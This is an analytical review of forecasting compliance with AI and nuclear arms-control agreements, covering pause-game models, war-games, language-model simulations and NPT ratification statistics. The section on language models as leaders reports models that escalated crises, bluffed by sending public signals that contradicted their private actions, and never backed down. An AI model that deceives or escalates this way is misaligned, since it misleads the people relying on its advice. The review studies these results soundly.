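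| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

A state that learns of cheating will restart, because restarting gives it 1.0 rather than 0.6. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if it escapes detection and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time. On average, cheating leaves a state worse off if the chance of being caught in time is above 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

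"In time" means before the follower overtakes the paused leader, which at the start would take 12 months. The chance of a finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so a 32% chance within 12 months requires an m of 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27m, and avoiding a race raises it by 1.5, so neither state will accept an m above 0.056. Even at that maximum, inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of catching a cheat.

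In Gan's model, the pause freezes both states' AI capabilities, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with and needs less time to catch up, so inspectors have less time to detect it.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
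| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The monitoring needed passes 0.056 at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither state would be willing to pay for it. The date moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, after which the model no longer applies |
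| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

Plan A's pause would last five years.

Gan describes the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative, and the dates depend heavily on them. The main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both states race. Gan's simulation of the race puts the chance at 80%. At that level of risk, the leader would at first rather let the follower win than restart, so its threat to respond isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version of the simulation, where a race carries a 28% chance of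 catastrophe, the agreement lasts about three days. The conclusion that the window shrinks is much safer than any of the dates, because it holds in every variant that begins with a window.

The shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is worth having. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced AI first. The simulation also assumes that computing power keeps growing. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking, so a treaty that limited chip production might last longer than one that only paid for more inspectors.

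Deterrence as defined in the model may not satisfy a nervous government either. At the 32% threshold, a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the states would need an m of about 0.19 at the start of the pause, more than three times the most either would accept.

Gan accounts for the cost of monitoring but not for the secrets it can reveal. Coe and Vaynman consider only the secrets and treat the cost of inspectors as negligible. An actual agreement would face both problems. If inspections also expose secrets, the pause would probably fail earlier than Gan calculates.

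### Breakout and technology sharing

Aarne and Petrie use a simpler model to ask when a state would break out of an agreement. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. U is the value of winning, d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. Neither state cheats when:

U(1 − d)w < 1

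If U is 1.5 and d is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as w is below 74%. Quick detection keeps w close to 50% because the rival can respond before the cheater builds a lead. Gan asks whether inspectors will discover cheating in time, whereas Aarne and Petrie assume it will eventually be discovered and ask how far ahead the cheater will be by then.

They also state that the agreement is stable for any w if d is greater than 1/U, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U. The difference matters most when the prize is large. If U is 4, their rule requires a risk of catastrophe above 25%, but the correct threshold is 75%.

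They acknowledge that assuming defeat is as bad as catastrophe also makes agreements look more stable. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74% falls to 61%. A state already well ahead may not sign. With an 80% chance of winning, it would value the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so the other side would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08.

If chips only report violations, each side keeps a large stock of unrestricted computing power, so a collapse of the agreement could lead to a sudden, dangerous race. Chips that block violations avoid this, but a state that secretly bypassed the block would gain a big advantage over rivals whose chips still enforced the rules.

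*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models an agreement that rewards the laggard for complying. In this repeated game, the laggard gives up research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and they go back to competing.

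A deal in which the leader shares with the laggard can work only if the gap between them makes both prefer the deal. In one example, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a gap of three, the leader is too far ahead to bother sharing. Paying the laggard in cash sometimes fails where sharing works, because the gap keeps growing until the leader has no reason to pay, and the laggard expects this.

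Stafford and Trager find that the deal can survive for some parameter values even if the leader can't monitor the laggard's research at all. This is consistent with the detection threshold, because the laggard may gain nothing by cheating. Research costs money and can cause accidents, and the laggard gets the leader's older discoveries anyway. When the gain from cheating, G, is zero or negative, the threshold no longer applies.

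They compare this deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The comparison is weaker for the United States and China because the laggard in the model accepts that its rival will develop transformative AI first, and it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that.

### Whether China would sign in order to cheat

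Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. They cite China's record on trade agreements and compare it to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. They add that China is behind in AI models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues more broadly that China and Russia don't want the stability the United States seeks. Both papers come from the National Institute for Public Policy, so they aren't independent of each other.

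Gan's model gives some support to the point about being behind. In its main example, each state gets half the control over the outcome if both race. If the leader would instead get 60%, the follower gains less from a pause that preserves its position. The follower's detection threshold rises from 32% to 43%, while the leader's falls to 17%, and the pause can hold only until month 2.9 instead of month 18.9. A weaker China would therefore need closer watching than the United States, but a 43% threshold falls far short of showing that no agreement could work.

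The historical analogies are less persuasive. Stafford and Trager note that after the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and Russia each cut their deployed strategic warheads to about 6,000, the treaty's limit. These cuts are poor evidence that Moscow signed in order to cheat, though this doesn't prove that the treaty caused them. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible even when relations were tense, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

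The United States has reasons to cheat too. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that it is publicly committed to winning the race, and that its vice-president told the 2025 Paris AI summit he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader can break its promise by concealing discoveries. A leader that expects to win also has less reason to sign. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before it is useful to ask how to enforce it.

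Chinese intentions probably matter less to a forecast than whether the United States could detect cheating in time and would respond. China would have little to gain by signing in bad faith if both were true, but otherwise even an agreement it signed sincerely might not last. A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would not prove bad faith, since Britain also refused inspections between the wars, and Iraq obstructed them when it had no banned weapons.

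### Firms and agencies that disobey

All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker, but a government can keep its promise while a company breaks it. Putnam would call this involuntary defection.

Suppose a government intends to comply, but ten AI companies each have a 5% chance per year of secretly breaking the rules. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If rivals punish the government for any violation they detect, complying is worth −0.4pL instead of 0, and the threshold becomes:

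p > G/(G + 0.6L)

With G at 4 and L at 6, that is about 53% instead of 40%. Honest governments now risk punishment too, so they have less reason to be honest. Better policing at home, which lowers the 40%, helps more here than better inspection by rivals. A company has its own threshold, and a fine that is small next to the profit from a better model won't deter it.

Government agencies are harder to police. A military or intelligence service might hide a project from the officials who prepare the declarations, so the government would unknowingly submit a false one. Aarne and Petrie's precautions for chip factories include checking whether staff have connections to national intelligence agencies. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections are riskiest for a state whose military owns the relevant sites. The agencies best able to hide a violation may therefore also have the strongest grounds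 for keeping inspectors out.

Rivals will find it hard to tell whether a company disobeyed its government or helped it cheat. The problem is worse for China, where the government and the technology sector are closely linked, as Stafford and Trager note. A treaty could give a government a grace period to stop and punish a company before rival governments respond. That would protect honest governments, but a dishonest one could blame a company and use the time to extend its lead. In Gan's main example, a two-month grace period would have the same effect as a two-month delay in restarting, and the pause could hold only until month 10.9.

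## Simulated leaders: human exercises and language models

Game models fix each side's options and payoffs before play begins. In a simulation, people or language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) play governments and companies and decide what to do as events unfold. They can do things a fixed payoff table doesn't allow, such as inventing a deal that nobody wrote into the rules, misreading a rival, or switching from trying to win a race to trying to stop it. But when a simulation gives a surprising result, it is hard to find the assumption responsible and change it. In Gan's model, an analyst can do this with the cost of monitoring.

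### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams. Two play governments, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and a full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

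Each round represents two years:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it makes up itself, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It commits to these choices before it knows what the others have chosen, and it can keep them secret.
3. The facilitator decides what happens, using judgement, dice, and each team's scores for money and for soft, hard and cyber power.

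If the teams conclude a treaty, the facilitator can add a "defection check", in which each party hears how easy cheating would be and then says in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. The more effort the parties put into verification, the harder cheating is.

The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Agreements to slow its development or to develop it jointly arose in "few games", and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many. When one did arise, the defection check usually found that at least one team with a lot of research capacity had cheated. American and Chinese teams often began negotiating only near the end, and under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. Some hasty deals broke down in the closing minutes, leading to cyberattacks or war. When an election passed the American presidency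 from a Democrat to a Republican, other teams could no longer rely on earlier agreements, although much depended on how the players portrayed the new president.

Games can often end with at least one defection even when each party is more likely than not to comply. If a treaty has four parties and each independently has a 30% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. Most parties could therefore have kept their word in games that the facilitators remember as failures.

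These observations come mostly from the facilitators' memories. The firm counts are of basic facts about the games, such as how many there were, where they took place and who played. Facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The form asked about agreements between states or companies, so a count should be possible for those 17. Instead, the three facilitators reread their own forms, listed what they had learned, and sorted the lists into themes together. They had also designed the game and co-written the article, which they acknowledge as a source of bias. Words like "usually" and "common" in their account therefore reflect impressions.

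They report that no team able to deploy the most advanced AI delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This observation is harder to dismiss because three people could misremember how often something happened, but they would probably remember an exception. In some games, players paused development at an earlier stage, and this often prevented a catastrophe. So the games give some support to the idea that an agreement has to come before anyone is close to winning.

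### What the organisers put in

The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted first. They also made AI advance faster than they expected, to challenge players' assumptions, and were surprised when real progress turned out closer to the game than to their estimates. Their finding that governments in the game react too slowly is partly a result of these rules.

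Who plays also affects the results. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight online and none in China. In at least 39, some of the players had expert knowledge of AI. The five conference games were all at gatherings of the effective altruism movement, where many members worry about AI catastrophe. These players tended to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, which is evidence of how Western AI specialists imagine the Chinese government. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one, and playing an unfamiliar government must be harder still.

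Players also face no real consequences, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the result. They may be more willing to cheat because they won't be sanctioned, but they may also be more willing to give up the lead because they won't lose an election or a war.

RAND's exercises avoid the problem of Westerners playing China because no one plays China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which players advise the American president. The players first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or counter China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding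 with China.

This can't show whether the two countries would agree, because nobody could respond on China's behalf. It does show that American advice may depend on the same comparison as in Roussel and colleagues' game, between the harm from losing control and the harm from losing the race. Girven, writing about the wider RAND project, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios. With that many runs, the organisers could change one fact, such as whether inspectors can detect a secret programme, and count how many groups then recommend a deal.

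### Language models as leaders

Researchers can run a simulation thousands of times with language models, whereas assembling people is expensive. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which every model tested escalated conflicts between nations, and a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results. They conclude that if governments let such models guide military decisions, nobody could enforce an arms control agreement, because there is no way to verify that a model won't escalate. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive.

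More capable models have not clearly become better stand-ins for leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action didn't have to match, so Payne could measure bluffing. The models bluffed often enough to make promises unreliable, and threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side back down.

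No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and the most any model did was reduce the level of violence. Real leaders sometimes do back down, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, so a forecaster who relied on these models would have failed to predict how that crisis ended. But the game's design may partly explain this behavior. Every game ended with a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout, which left little room for a settlement both sides could accept.

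Deadlines also had a large effect on who won. Claude won all its games against other models when there was no deadline but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. These rates come from at most eight games each, so the exact figures mean little, but changes this large suggest that a single feature of the scenario could also strongly affect the outcome of a simulated treaty negotiation.

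*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of which states would join an agreement. The researchers asked eight models to advise states in 151 scenarios, 25 of which concern whether to cooperate with an agreement limiting nuclear weapons or their spread. They varied which of 107 countries faced the choice in those 25 and added sentences to the scenarios in every domain, producing 9,514 prompts overall. Each model answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

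The models gave different answers about arms control. About 72% of GLM-4.7's answers and 69% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's opposed cooperating, while 59% of ERNIE 4.5's and 56% of GPT-5.2's favoured it. A forecaster could therefore get opposite forecasts from different models. A model's aggressiveness in a crisis also did not predict its answers on treaties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but its answers opposed cooperating on arms control more often than those of five of the other seven models.

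The models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. All five answers matched on 65% of the arms control prompts, ranging from 48% for ERNIE to 86% for Gemini. That is more consistent than random guessing, since ERNIE's five answers would have matched on only about 8% of prompts if it had cooperated at random 59% of the time. But one run is still a poor forecast. The order of the options also mattered. Llama 4 Maverick chose whichever came second in 65% of its arms control answers. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order every time, which keeps this from distorting the averages, but an official who asks a model only once could still get an answer skewed by the order.

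A refusal to cooperate may also reflect the lack of an option to cooperate on conditions. When Jensen and colleagues reran a few prompts with a "none of the above" option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. The check covered only three scenarios, but negotiators spend most of their time on conditions, and a choice between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" leaves them out. Jensen and colleagues also have no answers from human experts to the same questions, so they can't say which model, if any, resembles a government.

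### Where simulations may be more reliable

Comparisons between versions of a game may be more trustworthy than the level of conflict in any one version. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini in a game where each side gains from mutual restraint but may be tempted to strike first. It finds that moving from two powers to several raises the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. The main effects appear within each model, even though some models go to war far more often than others. If that pattern holds for treaties, a simulation could help a diplomat judge whether adding a third power would make a deal less stable, but it would not give a believable probability that the deal will survive.

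The same experiment suggests another explanation for the broken agreements in Intelligence Rising. War was also more likely when the game had a fixed number of periods. Unlike a government, which has to deal with its rivals the year after it cheats, a team in the last round has no future relationship to protect. Some of the late defections may have happened because the game was about to end.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests seven versions of language models in a game where two to five AI companies race each other. Each company can develop slowly and safely, or go faster and risk losing its final reward. The models could repeat the rules well, but many were poor at tracking the state of the game and calculating expected payoffs. Their strategies were also more extreme than those in published data from human players. A model that consistently chooses to race may therefore be miscalculating,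 and more runs would repeat the error.

### Recalling and predicting

A language model's training data may also include the outcome it is asked to predict, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with human players. For example, training data that covers 2025 may include reports that the United States voted against the test ban resolution that November. If an analyst asks the model to play the American ambassador and it votes no, it may have inferred what the Trump administration wanted or repeated the reported result. Removing the country's name doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the model may still identify the events from other details.

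Jensen and colleagues reduce this risk by rewriting historical situations so that they no longer describe a particular case, but this leaves no real decision to compare the answers with. Models can also recall a country's declared policy. In the "none of the above" check, a quarter of the answers with China as the acting state cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A model that repeats declared policy will misjudge any leader who is posturing, as Schmidt was at the Bonn summit.

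In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models play members of the UN Security Council and cast 17,430 votes on draft resolutions from 1994 to 2024. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 0.675 on votes before the end of its training data and 0.528 on later ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on yes, no and abstain votes, so a model that always votes yes would score 0.333. GPT-4o kept some ability to predict votes it couldn't have read about, but lost much of its apparent skill. The most likely reason is that it recalled earlier votes from its training data, though the later votes may also have been harder to predict. Testing the rule "each state votes as it did last time" on both periods would help to distinguish these explanations.

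Researchers can look for signs of recall even when the answer is already public. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tests models on an international survey published before the models were queried. A model that had memorised the survey should reproduce each country's figure almost exactly, so the researchers compare its errors with that pattern and test how removing or altering information in the prompt affects its answers. An analyst could similarly alter the description of a treaty, replacing a binding ban with voluntary principles. If the model's forecast of the American vote doesn't change, it may be recalling the actual vote rather than reasoning about American interests.

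A cleaner approach is to test the model on decisions made after its training ends. To keep the test fair, analysts would fix the model, the prompts and the number of runs in advance, supply only documents that existed before each decision, and block internet access so that the model could not look up the result. The model would give a probability for each state, and analysts would compare its squared-error score with those of a forecast that no state changes its position and the average forecast of a few dozen specialists. They would also report separately how well the model did on the states that changed course.

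It would also help to test the model without a country role, as a control. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to judge UN General Assembly resolutions on their content alone, without representing anyone. If a model votes the same way when playing Pakistan's ambassador as it does with no role, its answers reveal little about Pakistan.

Liang and colleagues have run the central part of this test, comparing results from before and after the end of training, but they used Security Council votes and a model that is now several generations old. General Assembly votes would allow a much larger test. The UN's archive holds 5,620 resolutions with recorded votes from 80 annual sessions, or about 70 a session, and around 150 states voted on each contested resolution. Treaty membership changes much more slowly, so researchers would have to pool many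 treaties, or wait years, to learn whether a model can predict which state will join next.

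## Statistical studies of past treaties

Few states join a treaty in any one year, so political scientists have mostly used decades of records to study which states join and when. They look for characteristics that distinguish states that joined from those that stayed out, and early joiners from late ones. Their best-studied case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It recognises five nuclear powers, and every other member gives up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

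### How a regression works

A regression gives each characteristic a weight. In a logistic regression, a state's score is a starting number plus the weights of the characteristics it has, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability.

Suppose the starting number is −1 and the weights are −1 for a hostile neighbour, +1 for a powerful ally and +2 for having voted for the treaty at the UN. A state that has a hostile neighbour and voted yes scores 0, which is a 50% chance of joining. If it also has a powerful ally, it scores 1, or 73%. A state with a hostile neighbour, no ally and no yes vote scores −2, or 12%. Software, rather than the analyst, chooses the weights that make the actual record of joining and refusing most probable.

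A variable can have a large weight without being a cause. Governments that like a treaty tend to vote for it and then join it, so the vote can be an excellent predictor of joining even if it has no influence on that decision.

A logistic regression of this kind treats a state that joined in 1969 the same as one that joined in 1995. A survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, estimates the chance that a state still outside the treaty will join in a given year. It also allows a state's characteristics to change from year to year, as when the state gains an ally. In the most common version, the Cox model, each characteristic multiplies the rate of joining by e raised to its weight. A weight of −0.53 multiplies the rate by 0.59, a 41% reduction.

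### Who joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and when

Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar asked in 2004 when and why countries join the NPT. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, describes their study as covering a wide range of security, economic and political motives, including some that depend on each other. A defence pact, for example, may matter much more to a country with dangerous neighbours than to a safe one.

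Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, derives his predictions from a simple bargain. The nuclear powers offer a country a reward (a) for joining and threaten a penalty (d) for staying out. The country would gain z from being the only one in a local rivalry with nuclear weapons, and building them would cost it c. It joins if:

a ≥ z − c − d

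If c is 3 and d is 2, a country with a z of 4 joins without a reward, one with a z of 10 needs a reward of 5, and one with a z of 20 needs a reward of 15. A single reward for every country either gives the first more than it needs or is too small to bring in the third. Verdier argues that the superpowers therefore relied on the treaty alone for countries that were easy to persuade, added private deals such as defence guarantees for harder ones, and excluded and punished the hardest.

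He tests part of this with a Cox model of 157 countries, which leaves out the five recognised nuclear powers. The countries in the model spent a combined 1,246 years outside the treaty, and 151 of them ratified it, so in an average year about 12% of those still outside ratified. The table shows how much each characteristic changed the rate of ratification.

| Characteristic | Change in the rate of ratification |
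|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with another state | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact | −57% |
| Income per person one standard deviation above the mean | −35% |
| Population one standard deviation above the mean | −23% |
| US aid per person one standard deviation above the mean | +4% |
| The years 1991–2002 | +131% |

A long-running rivalry here means at least six militarised disputes between two states over 20 years. If a country with neither a rivalry nor a guarantee has a 12% chance of ratifying each year, a rivalry lowers that to about 7% and a guarantee raises it to about 20%. After ten years, the chance of having ratified is 72% with neither, 52% with a rivalry and 90% with a guarantee. A country with both is back at 12% a year, because the two effects cancel out. Richer and larger countries were slower to join, which fits the bargain,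 since they can more easily afford a bomb.

The evidence for an effect of threats is weaker than the table suggests. In Verdier's first version, none of his measures of danger or protection was statistically significant. They became significant only after he added a variable for the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American states, whose members were slow to ratify. He has no ready explanation for this. The pattern also doesn't hold for every member, since he lists Mexico, Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia among the countries that ratified quickly, while Brazil, Argentina and Chile took decades. The assumption that rivalry has the same proportional effect over time also failed a statistical test, so 41% is an average that may be wrong for both 1970 and 2000.

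A country's own level of democracy made no significant difference. Way and Weeks (2012) report that earlier research similarly found that domestic political institutions explained surprisingly little about who tries to build nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against the view that domestic politics decides what happens to treaties. But a democracy score is a crude measure of domestic politics, since it would be the same whether a president had 67 friendly senators or 48.

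### Pressure that the data leave out

O'Mahoney shows that the value the United States placed on non-proliferation changed quickly, whereas Verdier assumes that the superpowers always valued it equally because he sees no reason for a change. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ordered that there be "no arm twisting" of other states over the NPT. His adviser Henry Kissinger secretly told Japan that the United States didn't want it to ratify, to keep China uncertain about Japan's intentions. Within five days of India's nuclear test in May 1974, Nixon ordered a review of policy on the treaty, and the United States was soon pressing Italy and Japan to ratify.

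A regression can credit the wrong cause for a ratification, as South Korea's case shows. South Korea had an American defence guarantee and ratified in 1975, so it counts as evidence that the guarantee worked. But it already had the guarantee when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the guarantee can't explain why it waited seven years and then ratified. O'Mahoney finds that it ratified because Canada threatened to withhold nuclear cooperation. Canada was neither a superpower nor a nuclear power, and Verdier's data have no variable for Canadian threats.

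Threats to cut off supplies are also hard to detect in data on what countries received, because a country that ratifies to keep its supply of uranium gets the same uranium as before. O'Mahoney cites Matthew Fuhrmann's finding that, on average, NPT members were no more likely than other states to get civilian nuclear technology, and possibly less likely. That finding may miss cases where such a threat worked.

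Another explanation, from Kaplow (2022) in *Membership*, is that states joined when they believed the treaty was working. He finds that the number of members, the strength of verification and enforcement, and a history of cooperation explain joining better than American pressure does. But Verdier found that the number of earlier ratifications had no noticeable effect, or a slightly negative one. The disagreement is hard to settle because the number of members rose almost every year, so its effect is difficult to separate from those of other changes over the same period. Verdier does agree that verification mattered. Ratification ran at about half its usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when nuclear exporters had stopped coordinating and inspections were weak, and it recovered after both improved. However, the Cold War also ended around then, and a variable for a range of years can't separate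 its effect from the effects of those improvements.

### The selection effect

Determining whether a treaty changed anyone's behaviour is even harder. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no interest in a weapon, and the other 20 each have a 50% chance of trying to build it. A treaty attracts 75 of the uninterested countries and five of the interested ones. On average, 2.5 of its 80 members will try to build the weapon, or about 3%, compared with 7.5 of the 20 non-members, or 37.5%. Non-members are 12 times as likely to try, although the treaty had no effect on any country. The difference is due to a selection effect, because the uninterested countries were more likely to join.

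The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a nearly pure example of a treaty joined by states that already met its main requirement. None of its members has nuclear weapons, and none had any when governments adopted it.

The best-known argument about the selection effect concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) rules, a legal commitment members can accept not to restrict payments for things like imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted it imposed fewer restrictions than those that had not, and concluded that the commitment constrained them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that governments accept it when they are already able and willing to keep it, and that the IMF encourages them to wait until then. When she modeled acceptance and compliance jointly to allow for unrecorded influences on both, such as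 a finance minister's belief in open markets, most of the commitment's apparent effect disappeared.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year using matching, which compares governments that accepted the commitment with others that looked equally likely to accept it but hadn't. They still found an effect. Both methods depend on assumptions that nobody can check. Matching assumes that the analyst has recorded everything important that governments considered. Von Stein's method can allow for unrecorded influences, but it assumes a particular mathematical relationship between them. Both sides could be partly right, since a commitment can attract governments that mean to keep it and still make it harder for their successors to break.

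CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 quantitative studies found an association between the treaty and less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no association. In the most careful of these studies, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) estimated how likely each country was to have ratified in each year, paired members with non-members that were otherwise very similar, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated chance of pursuit was 1.14% a year for members, about one-sixth of the 6.65% for non-members.

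That effect is large, and CSIS notes that an unrecorded influence would have to be quite strong to reverse its direction. A government's intention to build a bomb is an obvious candidate. A government that wants one has strong reason to hide it, so two countries that look identical in the data may have opposite intentions. Finance ministers have much less reason to conceal their views on import payments, so von Stein's objection is probably stronger for weapons treaties than for agreements on payments. Verdier adds to the worry by finding that mostly the same characteristics predict joining the treaty and not seeking weapons. He suggests treating the two as a single decision, in which case there may be no effect of membership left to estimate.

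The data on compliance are uncertain too. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but after 1981 it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme with 7,000 employees that inspectors failed to find for nearly a decade. A researcher working in 1989 would have recorded Iraq as complying. Since few countries have sought nuclear weapons, correcting a handful of such errors can change a study's findings.

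The comparison could also understate the treaty's effect. If Brazil is less likely to seek weapons because Argentina has joined, the treaty is restraining a non-member, but the comparison counts Brazil's restraint as evidence that membership makes no difference. Using data on violations of non-proliferation rules, Kaplow (2014) finds strong support for the related idea that states' compliance depends partly on the regime's past record, because they want other states to reciprocate their restraint.

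### High compliance and shallow obligations

Even if members comply because of a treaty, it may have required very little of them. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this explains much of the high compliance with treaties. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their view, most treaties are shallow, so states can easily comply without enforcement. For example, if governments agreed to cap AI training runs at ten times the size of the largest run any company planned, every government would comply without any company changing its plans.

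Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. In their view, most violations come from ambiguous wording, from governments that lack the capacity to do what they promised, or from the time it takes to carry out large changes. They therefore favored clearer rules and practical help, and thought punishment mostly irrelevant. Downs and his colleagues objected that this evidence came from treaties that asked too little of states to tempt them to cheat. They argued that states gain more by cheating as obligations get deeper, so enforcement becomes essential even if shallower treaties didn't need it.

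The NPT suggests that the same treaty can require more of some members than of others. Verdier thinks that Mexico, Senegal and Morocco would probably have given up the nuclear option for much less than the treaty offered. Sweden, which had a weapons programme until 1972, made a real concession. An overall compliance rate combines both kinds of member and mostly reflects the states that gave up little. Violations also differ in their causes. Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea had all signed but, by Verdier's account, began cheating anyway, and Iraq's hidden programme is hard to attribute to ambiguous wording.

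Chayes and Chayes's argument may be more persuasive about AI than about these four states. An AI agreement would probably contain new and contested terms, such as what counts as a single training run, and many governments would struggle to monitor their own companies. An analyst who records every breach as cheating would then overestimate how many governments were acting in bad faith. But limits that stop companies from building the models they want are deep, so compliance rates from shallower treaties are a poor guide to compliance with such limits.

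### The gap between signing and ratifying

Some states sign a treaty and then never become bound by it. In an analysis published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied this ratification gap using the centre's arms control database. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of weapons between countries, has the largest gap in absolute numbers, with 33 states (25% of its signatories) that have not ratified it. The gap is 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It is 100% for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but only because negotiators designed the deal as a political agreement to avoid a vote in the US Senate.

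Current UN records show smaller gaps. Of 143 states, 25 (17%) have yet to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty, and 21 of 95 (22%) have yet to ratify the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Many states that look as if they will never ratify are probably just slow.

The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty under an earlier president but never ratified it, and in April 2019 President Trump announced that the country would withdraw. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the longer a treaty waits for ratification, the more likely a change of government is to intervene. Verdier's model does not allow for such reversals, because he assumes that states almost never take back a ratification. That assumption was reasonable for the NPT, where he counted North Korea as the one exception, but it would be a poor one for the nuclear test ban, since Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

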